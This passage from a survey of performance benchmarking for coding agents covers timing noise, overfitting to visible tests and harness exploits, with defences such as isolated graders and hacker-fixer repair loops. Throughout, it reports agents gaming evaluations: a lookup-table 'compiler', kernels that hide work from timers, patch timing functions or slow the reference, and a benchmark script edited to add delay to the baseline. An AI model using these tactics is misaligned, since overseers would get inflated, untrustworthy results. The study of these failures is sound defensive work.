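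The choice of rule also affects rankings. The eight submissions appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, which order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. The GPT-5 submission is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the number of pairs ordered differently fell to 6, so the scoring rule explains part of the mismatch and the tasks explain some of the rest. When they kept the harmonic mean but raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank and the leader dropped to third. They offer 0.5 as a diagnostic, not as the correct value.

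Ma and colleagues checked their score by timing finished patches from three agents in three separate runs. Each agent's score moved by less than 1%, and they concluded that the differences between systems reflect ability, not measurement noise. But this check covers only timing noise, because they ran each agent just once per task. An agent that failed a task might solve it on a second attempt, and if the task were heavily weighted, that would move the score by far more than 1%.

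### Agents vary from run to run

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu (2026) measured this second kind of variation while deciding whether to adopt "caveman mode", a popular prompting trick that tells an agent to write tersely and supposedly saves time and money. He gave GPT-5.5 the same small optimisation task repeatedly, with and without the trick.

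After one run with the trick and one without, the trick looked clearly better. The agent's code ran 1.027 times as fast as the original with the trick and 0.987 times as fast without it, and the run with the trick cost about half as much. After two runs of each, the average speed-ups were equal. After 50 runs, the averages were 1.03 with the trick and 1.01 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.1), although the savings in cost and time were statistically convincing. The trick probably made results worse on a second optimisation task and on a task that involved writing a game-playing program. It still reduced cost on the second optimisation task, but the cost saving on the game task was uncertain. After trying more models and settings, Luu decided that the trick was not worth using.

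The standard deviation between runs on the first task was 0.075, or about 7.5% of the program's speed. The best and worst GPT configurations Luu tried averaged 1.055 and 0.986, less than one standard deviation apart. If every configuration varied this much, the worse one would score higher in a single run of each about one time in four. To detect a true difference of 2% reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% level), an experimenter would need about 220 runs of each version, or roughly $9,300 at the average costs he reports.

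Luu spent about 15 seconds writing the prompt for each benchmark and warns against reading much into the results. He checked the outliers, and the slowest results were still slow on an otherwise idle machine. Most of the spread therefore probably comes from differences in the quality of the agent's code rather than from timing error. This variation is useful to a loop that keeps or rejects individual patches, because it provides good patches to choose from, but it misleads anyone who picks a model, prompt or scaffold after a handful of runs.

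### Remedies and what they cost

The basic remedy for timing noise is to repeat the measurement and alternate between the versions. If the old code runs ten times and then the new code runs ten times, any drift, such as a processor heating up, affects one version more than the other. Alternating the runs spreads the drift over both. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an agent whose apparent gains did not hold up under more careful timing. The agent's revised instructions require it to keep an unchanged reference copy, warm up both versions in the same way, alternate runs in fresh processes, and compare the medians and the spread before accepting a small gain.

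Repeating timings takes machine time. If single timings have a standard deviation of 2%, each version must be run 32 times before a 1% gain is two standard errors above zero. At five minutes a run, as in Karpathy's loop, that takes more than five hours per candidate. *SWE-Opt* (2026) reduces this time by stopping once the timings are precise enough, up to a fixed limit. Stopping as soon as a candidate looks faster would be a mistake, because it gives the candidate more chances to pass by luck.

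Running the two versions in pairs can reduce the number of repeats, but only if the same disturbance affects both members of a pair. The variance of the difference between the two timings is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of one timing and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. In the chip-optimisation study, ρ was −0.001 over 1,354 pairs, so pairing removed no noise. Only 35% of the pairs whose times were known had run simultaneously. The study's acceptance test used 5 to 11 pairs per candidate, and a candidate with no real gain passed about 7 to 9% of the time.

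Repeated runs also let a program store its answer and reuse it. Deng and colleagues therefore time only the first run, which adds some variance, on average less than 3% of the run time.

To find out how large a gain the harness reports when there is none, an engineer can submit an unchanged copy of the code many times as if it were a patch. If the copy appears at least 3% faster in one comparison out of ten, a measured gain of 3% is weak evidence of a real improvement. The check also exposes systematic errors, such as an advantage for whichever version runs second. Ma and colleagues' timing check included a version of this test. It scored the expert patches against their own recorded speed-ups and got 1.000, 0.9986 and 1.0026. Those are averages over the whole benchmark, though, and give little information about the noise in any one task. The comparisons use machine time without producing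 improvements, and the engineer has to repeat them whenever the machine, the workload or the timing procedure changes.

Testing on several machines catches gains that depend on one processor, but it takes many more runs. The audit needed 8,880 replays to cover 740 patches. Testers must also decide whether to count a patch that is faster on Intel chips and slower on AMD chips, since it may be a real improvement for some users. Ma and colleagues took the less demanding approach of reducing timing noise on one machine, by giving each job its own processor cores and a fixed share of memory. This makes timings more repeatable but cannot show whether a gain carries over to other hardware.

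Finally, a loop can reject any gain that is not clearly larger than the noise. Deng and colleagues' PerfAgent has no such threshold when it picks the fastest of up to five patches. In one run it chose a patch with a speed-up of 5.87 over a later one with 5.85. That 0.3% difference is far below the timing variation they report. The choice did no harm, but a long series of such choices would fill a program with useless changes.

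A threshold also rejects small real gains. Twenty improvements of 1% compound to 22%, but a loop with a 5% minimum would reject every one. The chip-optimisation study set its minimum at only 0.5% and otherwise relied on repeated timing to guard against noise. A team that cannot run that many repeats can test several small changes together, but then it won't know which ones helped.

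## Code tuned to the visible test cases

A performance gain is fake if a patch speeds up only the cases in the benchmark, even when careful timing confirms the speedup. A coding agent running in a loop can tune a program to a large benchmark suite this way, even when its instructions forbid it.

### A regex engine that won its benchmark

FRE, the text-search engine Luu describes in *The benchmarkpocalypse*, is a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as a capital letter followed by three digits. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol worked on it in a loop for a month. Luu told the agent not to overfit but otherwise hardly supervised it. FRE was scored on rebar, a fairly comprehensive suite of regex benchmarks by the programmer Andrew Gallant. The goal was to beat the Rust programming language's regex library, which Luu calls the fastest general-purpose regex engine in existence.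 FRE roughly matched the library after about two weeks, and after two more it appeared to be 1.4 times as fast, by the geometric mean over all of rebar's benchmarks.

To check for overfitting, Luu needed benchmarks that the agent had not used. The first few he looked at were already part of rebar, and he did not trust an agent to write good ones. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a text-search tool that Gallant also maintains. These were too big to include in rebar. FRE was 10 times slower than Rust's library on them, excluding searches that took so long he gave up waiting.

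Luu then told the agent that a held-out set existed and that he would judge FRE on it. After further work, FRE was 2.4 times slower on the ripgrep benchmarks overall, and 4 times slower on the ones he thought mattered. He had used this trick before, and he reports that it works better than telling an agent to write general code. But he did not run a comparison that gave the agent the same extra time without the message, and he has tried too few examples to know whether the effect is general.

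Shortly before publishing, Luu spent a minute checking the rebar results and found that FRE's original lead was wrong too. He had told the agent to run the benchmarks exactly as rebar does, but it had changed the interface in a way that let FRE make extra optimisations. Once he corrected this, FRE was slower than Rust's library on rebar as well. The agent went on optimising, and the same thing happened again.

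| Stage | FRE against Rust's library on rebar |
|---|---|
| After a month | 1.4 times as fast |
| After Luu restored rebar's own interface | 1.5 times slower |
| After a few more hours of optimisation | 1.28 times as fast |
| After Luu removed further shortcuts | 1.4 times slower |
| After another night of optimisation | 1.5 times as fast (not checked) |

One of the later shortcuts involved the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`, which matches an entire text. Any ordinary text therefore contains one match, and FRE returned a count of one without reading the text. The count was correct, as was the result of the compiler optimisation that McCalpin accepted in 171.swim, but the benchmark was supposed to time a search, which FRE skipped. In another case, FRE searched a whole text at once where the benchmark called for a line-by-line search.

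These corrections leave less of the result to blame on overfitting. The altered interface had inflated the rebar result by a factor of about 2.1 (1.4 × 1.5). Without it, FRE was 1.5 times slower on rebar and 2.4 times slower on ripgrep's benchmarks, so the gap between the two suites was a factor of only 1.6. Even that gap may not all be due to overfitting, since ripgrep's benchmarks represent one particular use of regexes and rebar's cover many.

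Luu aimed to write the post in half an hour and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. The agent was constantly changing the code, so each figure describes only one version. He also ran the held-out comparison on an Arm processor whose special instructions FRE had been written to use, which arguably favoured FRE. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. The more reliable finding is that two short inspections each turned a clear lead for FRE over Rust's library into a deficit.

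### How often gains fail to carry over

Researchers at Weco AI measured the same problem over many more runs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). They reprint the study in an appendix to a later paper, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Each task had a public score, which the agent optimised, and a private score, which only the researchers saw.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small graphics-processor program that performs one step of a neural network's calculations. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was how fast whole models trained with the kernel installed. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent had to improve heuristics for problems such as scheduling and packing. Here the public score came from a few test instances and the private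 score from the full hidden set.

Zhao and colleagues tested three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) in five versions of the loop, one plain and four with some form of self-critique. They ran each combination three times per task, with 100 steps per run. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score without improving the private one. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs.

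The ALE-Bench figure is close to a measure of overfitting, because the public and private instances are of the same kind. The KernelBench figure includes kernels that were unfit for training. The study's examples of exploits include switching off gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, and handling only a narrow range of array shapes. But the figure could also include sound kernels, because the study counted a faster kernel as hacking whenever the private speed-up was no greater than 1.0. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise can easily hide. The 73.8% therefore shows how often a faster kernel brought no measured benefit to training, not how often agents cheated.

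On KernelBench, the gap between the share of runs with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later ones increasingly exploit the public score. That may be right, but the gap could also have grown partly because more runs find a public gain as the search continues, and a run cannot count as hacking until it has found one. A growing gap does not by itself show that long searches destroyed real improvements made earlier.

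The self-critique step prompted the model to check its own history of code changes and scores for signs that it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If the model's output flagged likely exploitation, the loop added this warning to later prompts. The score and the rule for keeping changes stayed the same. In three versions the critique ran after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and in the fourth it ran whenever the public score reached a new best.

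| Self-critique | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Critiques after each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why critiques after 15% of steps should help on KernelBench when critiques after 10% or 20% do not. Each ALE-Bench figure comes from 90 runs on the same ten problems, so a few unusual problems could change it a lot. A team could not adopt any of these settings with confidence. The results also fit the incentives, since the loop still kept whatever raised the public score, even code the model had just criticised.

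### Programs that pass simple tests and fail combined ones

*SpecBench* extends the comparison from speeding up code to writing whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification warns that people will combine features in this way, and the reference solution passes all the visible and held-out tests.

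Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of held-out tests passed. They ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several models) under three search strategies, one of them modelled on Karpathy's *autoresearch*.

In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search strategy. Gaps were larger for weaker models and for longer programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. A line fitted to the 90th percentile of the gaps rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Its R² is only 0.21, so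 length is a rough guide to the gap on any one task.

The most extreme example came from the task of writing a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that recognised each test program and looked up its output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests, as would any loop that keeps whichever program scores higher on them.

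Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues accept that such failures are not deliberate but still include them in the reward hacking gap.

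The gap between scores on the visible and held-out tests reflects more than overfitting. The held-out tests are harder, so an unfinished program will do worse on them even if its author never saw any tests. Weaker models may have larger gaps only because they are worse at building large programs. A fairer measure of overfitting would subtract the gap of a program that nobody had tuned to the visible tests.

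*SpecBench* includes one program of roughly this kind, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had used a different suite, the GCC torture tests, a set of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents using one of the search strategies on the same task was 55 points. The comparison favours the supervised compiler because about half of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite. The compiler's result still suggests that some gap appears without any tuning to the visible tests.

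Nearly all of that compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs that C compilers must reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. It accepted them because the torture suite checks only that valid programs work. Visible tests can thus leave out an entire requirement, and even a developer who passes them all honestly will not notice.

Adding visible tests had mixed results when Zhao and colleagues tried it. They gave the agents tests of combined features, some as hard as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to, but not when the combinations are too difficult for it. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases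 often got worse.

### Shopify's template engine

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, announced the results of a similar loop on working software. The software was Liquid, Shopify's template engine, which turns page templates into finished web pages. In a message quoted on Shopify's engineering blog, Lütke reported that parsing and rendering together took 53% less time and created 61% fewer objects in memory. He added that the result was "probably somewhat overfit" but contained "absolutely amazing ideas".

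Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, counted 93 commits (recorded changes) from about 120 experiments, with 974 unit tests to guard against errors. Some of the changes he lists are more likely than others to help outside the benchmark. One split up templates by searching directly for single bytes instead of matching patterns, which should help with almost any template. Another stored the text forms of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which avoided 267 conversions each time the benchmark rendered its pages. That saving depends on how many of these numbers a page prints.

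In *Another template tokenizer implementation*, the outside developer jg-rp (2026) soon proposed a rival version and timed only the step that splits a template into pieces. On jg-rp's computer, Lütke's version ran this step 1.7 times as fast as the released one, so this part of the gain was real there. But the gain depended on Ruby's YJIT, which translates frequently used code into machine instructions as the program runs. With YJIT switched off, Lütke's version was no faster than the method Liquid had used several versions earlier. The timings came from Liquid's own benchmark, so they do not establish whether the gain extends to other templates.

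NewReleases' *gems liquid 5.12.0* lists the contents of the next release, which came out the same month, and Lütke's change is not among them. In May, Ubirata Online (2026) reported that Shopify had still not merged it and quoted the developer Josh Moody, who called the quality of the code "just bad".

### Tuning to one's own workload

Tuning code to a known workload can be a legitimate part of performance engineering, as another loop at Shopify shows. An engineer there used it to speed up the build of Polaris, a set of interface components, so that automated visual tests could start sooner. The loop found that the build was producing files that the next tool produced again from source, and that one step was processing all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The build became 65% faster. These improvements don't help anyone with a different build, but the engineer only wanted to speed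 up this one, so build time was a very close proxy for the goal. It wasn't a perfect proxy, because the loop also saved time by removing files that the project needed. The engineer discarded those changes by hand.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, had to decide where such specialisation ends and overfitting begins. Their benchmark consists of 12 working C programs with planted inefficiencies and a median length of about 15,000 lines. Each comes with a written request to make the program faster. The agent can read the code, including the program that runs the benchmark, but not the hidden correctness tests. If the agent's version passes those tests, its score is the original running time divided by the new one. Cui and colleagues ran each of seven combinations of model and scaffold once per task.

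After the first round, a few speed-ups were far too large to come from ordinary optimisation. The highest were 108, 110 and 493, whereas no verified speed-up exceeded 24. Cui and colleagues inspected the agents' work and listed seven shortcuts. In four of them, the program produced the expected answers without doing the work, and one of these also involved tampering with the output. In a typical case, the agent studied how the benchmark called the program, found regularities in the data, and rewrote the program to suit them. It did not change the test code, unlike agents that tamper with a timer.

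They discarded one of these results and repeated the other six runs with stricter instructions. The new wording hints at the original shortcuts. In one task, a function that looks up a value by its key must now return a value that the program actually stored. The benchmark evidently used a rule to generate values from keys, so an agent that knew the rule could calculate each value without storing anything. The instructions also forbid agents from analysing the benchmark's source code, although performance engineers normally start by studying the workload.

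Some of the agents that had taken shortcuts could also make real improvements. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had both used the same trick on a program for solving systems of equations. On the second attempt, GPT-5.5 made the program 13 times faster, while Kimi K2.6 did not speed it up. A fake gain is therefore weak evidence that no real gain was possible.

The audit could have missed a shortcut that only doubled a program's speed, because the search concentrated on extreme values and a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases. Leaving out results distorts the averages. GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean of the seven combinations, 9.9, compared with 9.2 for GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold, but it has no valid result on two tasks where every other combination gained little. On the nine tasks that both completed, the means are 9.8 for GLM-5.1 and 13.7 for GPT-5.5.

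Cui and colleagues compare the shortcuts with profile-guided optimisation, a standard technique in which a compiler observes how a program behaves on sample inputs and arranges the machine code to suit. This is also specialisation, but nobody considers it cheating. They distinguish the two by whether the method would bring a similar benefit if the benchmark's data were replaced with equivalent instances. A table of stored answers would fail this test, while code that exploits most keys being short would pass if most of the new keys were also short. Cui and colleagues offer this as a principle and do not report swapping the data and timing the same programs again.

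The criterion leaves open what counts as equivalent. Suppose an agent speeds up a sorting routine by assuming that its input is almost in order. If the program sorts log entries that arrive nearly in sequence, fresh logs are equivalent instances and the gain survives. In a general-purpose library, equivalent instances also include shuffled lists, and the gain may vanish. Whether the code is overfitted therefore depends on the range of intended uses, which a benchmark's designers have to specify. Cui and colleagues accept that the boundary between good engineering and overfitting has to be drawn case by case.

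Deciding this has become more important because specialised code is now cheap to write. Luu once worked on the index of Microsoft's search engine Bing. It contained several compilers because one very senior engineer had written a separate one for each place where speed mattered. Few people had both the skill to do this and an employer who would let them. Luu estimates that agents have cut the cost of such code by many orders of magnitude.

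FRE has a mode that translates a regex into machine code before searching. This can take several seconds, which is far too slow for a single quick search. But the mode did better than Rust's library on the held-out benchmarks that repeated the same search and did not count the preparation time. A company that applies one pattern to its logs all day might reasonably want it. For general use, Luu sees no reason to choose FRE over an established, well-tested library that is also faster.

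Whether specialised code is faster on average than a general program depends partly on how it handles cases outside its intended workload. Suppose it takes half as long as the general program on intended cases and ten times as long on all others. If the general program takes one unit of time for every case and p is the share of intended cases, the specialised program's average time is 0.5p + 10(1 − p). This is below 1 only if p is greater than about 95%. If the specialised program instead checks each case first and passes unfamiliar ones to the general program, those cases might take only 5% longer than with the general program alone. The average is then 0.5p + 1.05(1 − p), which is below 1 if p is greater than about 9%.

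cpakman (2026), in *Performance*, proposed a change to Liquid along these lines. It has a fast route for simple names such as `product.title`, which make up about 90% of real lookups by the developer's estimate, and it sends everything else through the original code. The change cut the benchmark's total time by 11%, much less than Lütke's 53%, but an unusual template would lose little speed.

A company tuning code to its own workload can also get equivalent instances easily. It can let the agent optimise on one month's recorded requests and time the result on the next month's, much as Shin tested his forecasting methods on later data. The maintainer of a public library has no such record. Luu points out that a meaningful overall score for regex engines would require knowing how people use regexes in practice, and that different uses might need separate scores. Until someone collects that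 information, an engine's average over a public suite is weak evidence of its speed for any particular user.

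## Gains made by exploiting the measuring program

A candidate that exploits the measuring program may be wrongly recorded as faster when it is no faster on any input, whereas code that overfits is at least faster on the benchmark's own cases.

### What a timing harness takes for granted

A typical performance harness works in six steps, each of which rests on an assumption that a candidate can break.

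1. Load the candidate's code. The harness often loads it into its own process, on the assumption that this changes nothing else. In Python, however, loaded code can replace functions that the harness uses, including the one that reads the clock.
2. Check its output against that of a trusted reference program. This assumes that the test inputs would expose a wrong program and that the candidate has to work out its own answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a safeguard against kernels that pick up the answer the reference program has just left in the graphics processor's memory.
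3. Start the timer. The assumption is that the candidate has not yet done any of the work. A candidate that stored its answer during the correctness check can simply return it once the timer is running.
4. Run the candidate. The timed run should do the same work as the checked run, but some candidates skip the calculation after passing the first check. Luu's regex engine broke the assumption in another way, through an altered interface that let it do less work than the benchmark intended.
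5. Stop the timer. This assumes that the work has finished. A graphics processor works through queues of tasks, called streams, while the main processor carries on, so a timer that watches one stream can miss work in another.
6. Report the speed-up, which is the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. This assumes that the reference ran at its normal speed. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe an agent that slowed the reference down instead of speeding up its own kernel. The harness reported a speed-up of 93,862.

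Keep-if-better loops are especially vulnerable to such exploits because one exploit can outscore every legitimate candidate, as happened with the faulty timer in the earlier toy example.

### A lower limit on run time

Some fake results are easy to recognise because they are physically impossible. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark around this idea at the chip maker NVIDIA. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, and each asks for a faster graphics-processor kernel. For every task, a tool counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes of data that the chip must move to or from memory. The chip's peak speeds then give a lower bound on the run time, which engineers call the speed of light (SOL):

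T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

One task multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving its 126 megabytes of data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the whole task takes at least 0.06 milliseconds.

The bound also sets the scale of the score. If T_b is the run time of an already optimised baseline and T_k that of the candidate, the score is

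S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a bound of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67.

A measured time below the bound triggers an audit but does not prove cheating. The tool counts work using only the dimensions of the data, so a correct kernel may be able to skip some of that work if many of the values are zero or repeated.

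The bound does not catch any exploit that keeps the reported time plausible. Suppose an honest kernel for the matrix task takes 0.30 milliseconds. A false reading of 0.01 milliseconds would stand out, but if half the kernel's work went untimed, the reading would be 0.15 milliseconds, which is still well above the bound. The gap between a kernel's true time and the bound is often large enough to allow this. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be ten times faster than the reference program and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

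Lin and colleagues therefore also relied on other checks. A language model reads the code before a kernel runs, and the harness monitors the run for suspicious behaviour. These checks rejected 589 submissions from NVIDIA's own optimising agents, or 14.5% of the total.

| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
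| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Confirming that the original functions are still in place |
| Hiding work from the timer in another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra streams |
| Reusing stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% | New copies of the inputs, at new memory addresses, for each run |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Several, including randomised correctness checks |

The largest category is also the most debatable, because a kernel that calculates with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones really is faster. Lin and colleagues allow it when the results stay within tight error limits. Without this category, the rate is 8.1%. But the count includes only what the checks caught, and Lin and colleagues say that new exploits still turn up occasionally, so a person reviews every kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

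Some of these defences also restrict honest work. The ban on extra streams rules out a legitimate way of running tasks in parallel, although Lin and colleagues expect most kernels for large language models to lose little from it.

### Fresh inputs and a fair reference

A benchmark with an accurate timer can still report a speed-up for a program that does nothing useful. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example among the kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench drew all its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel simply returned the input, and the harness recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

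The kernel took this shortcut only when the input had exactly the benchmark's dimensions and calculated properly otherwise, so testing it on arrays of other sizes would not have revealed it. Zhang and colleagues changed the input values but kept the dimensions, because tuning a kernel to known dimensions is normal practice. They tested each kernel on the original inputs, the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed most of the failures.

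They also corrected the reference program, which had run with a standard hardware feature for fast matrix multiplication switched off, so any kernel that used the feature looked fast by comparison. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than the reference on average.

Most of that fall came from the new reference program, so it does not measure cheating. The new reference alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the new inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected a further 2.4%. The inputs mattered most on problems with a single operation, where they cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new reference then cut it to 0.90. The model also made real gains. In a number format for which the reference already used the fast hardware by default, the model's kernels for problems that chain several operations were 1.63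 times as fast as the reference.

Even with both corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models tested still beat the reference. Two language models reviewed the code and both flagged the same six kernels, and a manual check confirmed that four were exploits. There may have been more, because kernels flagged by only one reviewer were not counted. The new inputs would also stop being useful in a loop that reported which of them a kernel had failed, because an agent could then add a special case for each.

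### Putting the evaluator out of reach

The harness exploits described so far work because the candidate shares a process, memory or files with the program that judges it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take such opportunities and how much it helps to separate them from the grader. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets, and every one has an honest solution. Agents face them singly or in chains, where later tasks need the results of earlier ones. A grader outside the agent's workspace recalculates the right answer. A separate set of fixed rules searches the log of the agent's actions for exploits, such as copying from an answer file or editing a test script, so an agent can solve a task and still count as having exploited it.

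Thaman tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest exploit rates, at 0%, and the highest were 11.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, every model's rate rose. The two Claude models reached 1.8% and 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 22.3%. For the two models with the highest rates, tasks that involved speeding up programs produced more exploits than any other family of tasks.

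In one example, an agent was asked to make a matrix-multiplication program four times faster. It barely changed the program, but edited the benchmark script to make fewer measurements and add a fixed delay to the baseline's time. The script then reported a speed-up of 5.1, of which a factor of 4.7 came from the edits. If the factors from the edits and the program multiply, the program itself ran only about 1.09 times as fast as before. Thaman describes this and similar examples as synthetic reconstructions of patterns that recurred in the tests, so the figures are illustrative and do not come from a particular run.

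Thaman then tried four defences, first one at a time and then together.

| Defence | Exploit rate, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files that the agent can read | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the workspace, write-protected files and strict checks on the output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

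The share that remained was slightly below the 1.3% expected if the defences had worked independently, so they complemented each other slightly. They did not noticeably hinder honest work, as agents completed 83.2% of the tasks without them and 82.8% with them. Part of the fall in cheating is automatic, since an agent cannot read an answer file that has been removed. The defences removed opportunities to cheat, but the result does not show that the agents became less inclined to do so.

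Write protection prevents only some cheating, as *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) showed with earlier models. Agents were given programming problems with tests that contradicted the written specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was how Claude Opus 4.1 usually cheated. But an agent could still write code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but also worsened results on ordinary problems. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on one set of problems, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

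Kernel benchmarks have begun to separate the evaluator from the code it tests, too. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in processes that the kernel cannot reach. It also installs the kernel in a complete AI system and times the whole system. A kernel that hides work in another stream gains nothing, because the system either has to wait for that work or produces wrong output. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit only if it can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel, which excludes submissions that call an existing library to do the work.

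Isolation protects the clock, the reference program and the recorded score, but it does not improve the test inputs. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did not tamper with the harness, so it would have passed even under the strictest isolation. A loop needs both isolation and good test inputs, and Karpathy's has only part of the first, since the agent can edit the time limit.

### Agents that attack and repair the harness

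Zhong, Segal and colleagues set out to repair harnesses before anyone exploited them, rather than afterwards as engineers usually do. They first had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing the models the code that checked the answers. The models found ways to pass 323 of the tasks (16%) without doing the work.

The remedy is a loop with three roles. A hacker agent tries to earn full marks without solving the task, and a fixer agent edits the checking code to block whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The hacker can read the checking code, which helps it find flaws that agents miss when they can't see the code. In 49 attempts without the code on the task with the 93,862-fold speed-up, no agent thought of slowing the reference program, but hackers that could read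 the code did so twice. Tasks that use the same harness also share their repairs.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repairs against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In some attacks the model received a description of an exploit from public reports, and in others it had to find its own. The KernelBench figures come from one task, because all 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark share the same harness. The other test used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

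| | Original harness | After the loop | After relaxing two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: known exploits that worked (Gemini) | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini's own attacks that worked | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Claude's own attacks that worked | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini's honest solutions accepted | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| KernelBench: Claude's honest solutions accepted | 90% | 0% | 92% |
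| Terminal Bench: known exploits that worked (Gemini) | 50% | 39% | – |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini's own attacks that worked | 39% | 17% | – |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini's honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% | – |

On KernelBench, the loop's final harness blocked every attack but also every honest solution. To save time, Zhong, Segal and colleagues had used a fixed reference program as the solver, which never called the standard function for loading custom kernels. The fixer could therefore block that function without failing the solver's check. The fixer corrected the problem in one round, but later rounds imported the faulty repair again from other tasks. When Zhong, Segal and colleagues afterwards showed the fixer an honest solution that the harness had rejected, it relaxed two of the repairs. The harness then accepted honest solutions again and still blocked every test attack.

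The Terminal Bench run used a language model as the solver, which prevented a collapse of this kind but not a loss of 11 percentage points. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for instance, the repaired checks rejected solvers that had legitimately modified the formula the model optimises. Some of the newly rejected attempts may have been wrong and passed the weaker checks by luck, so the loss of legitimate solutions could be smaller than 11 points.

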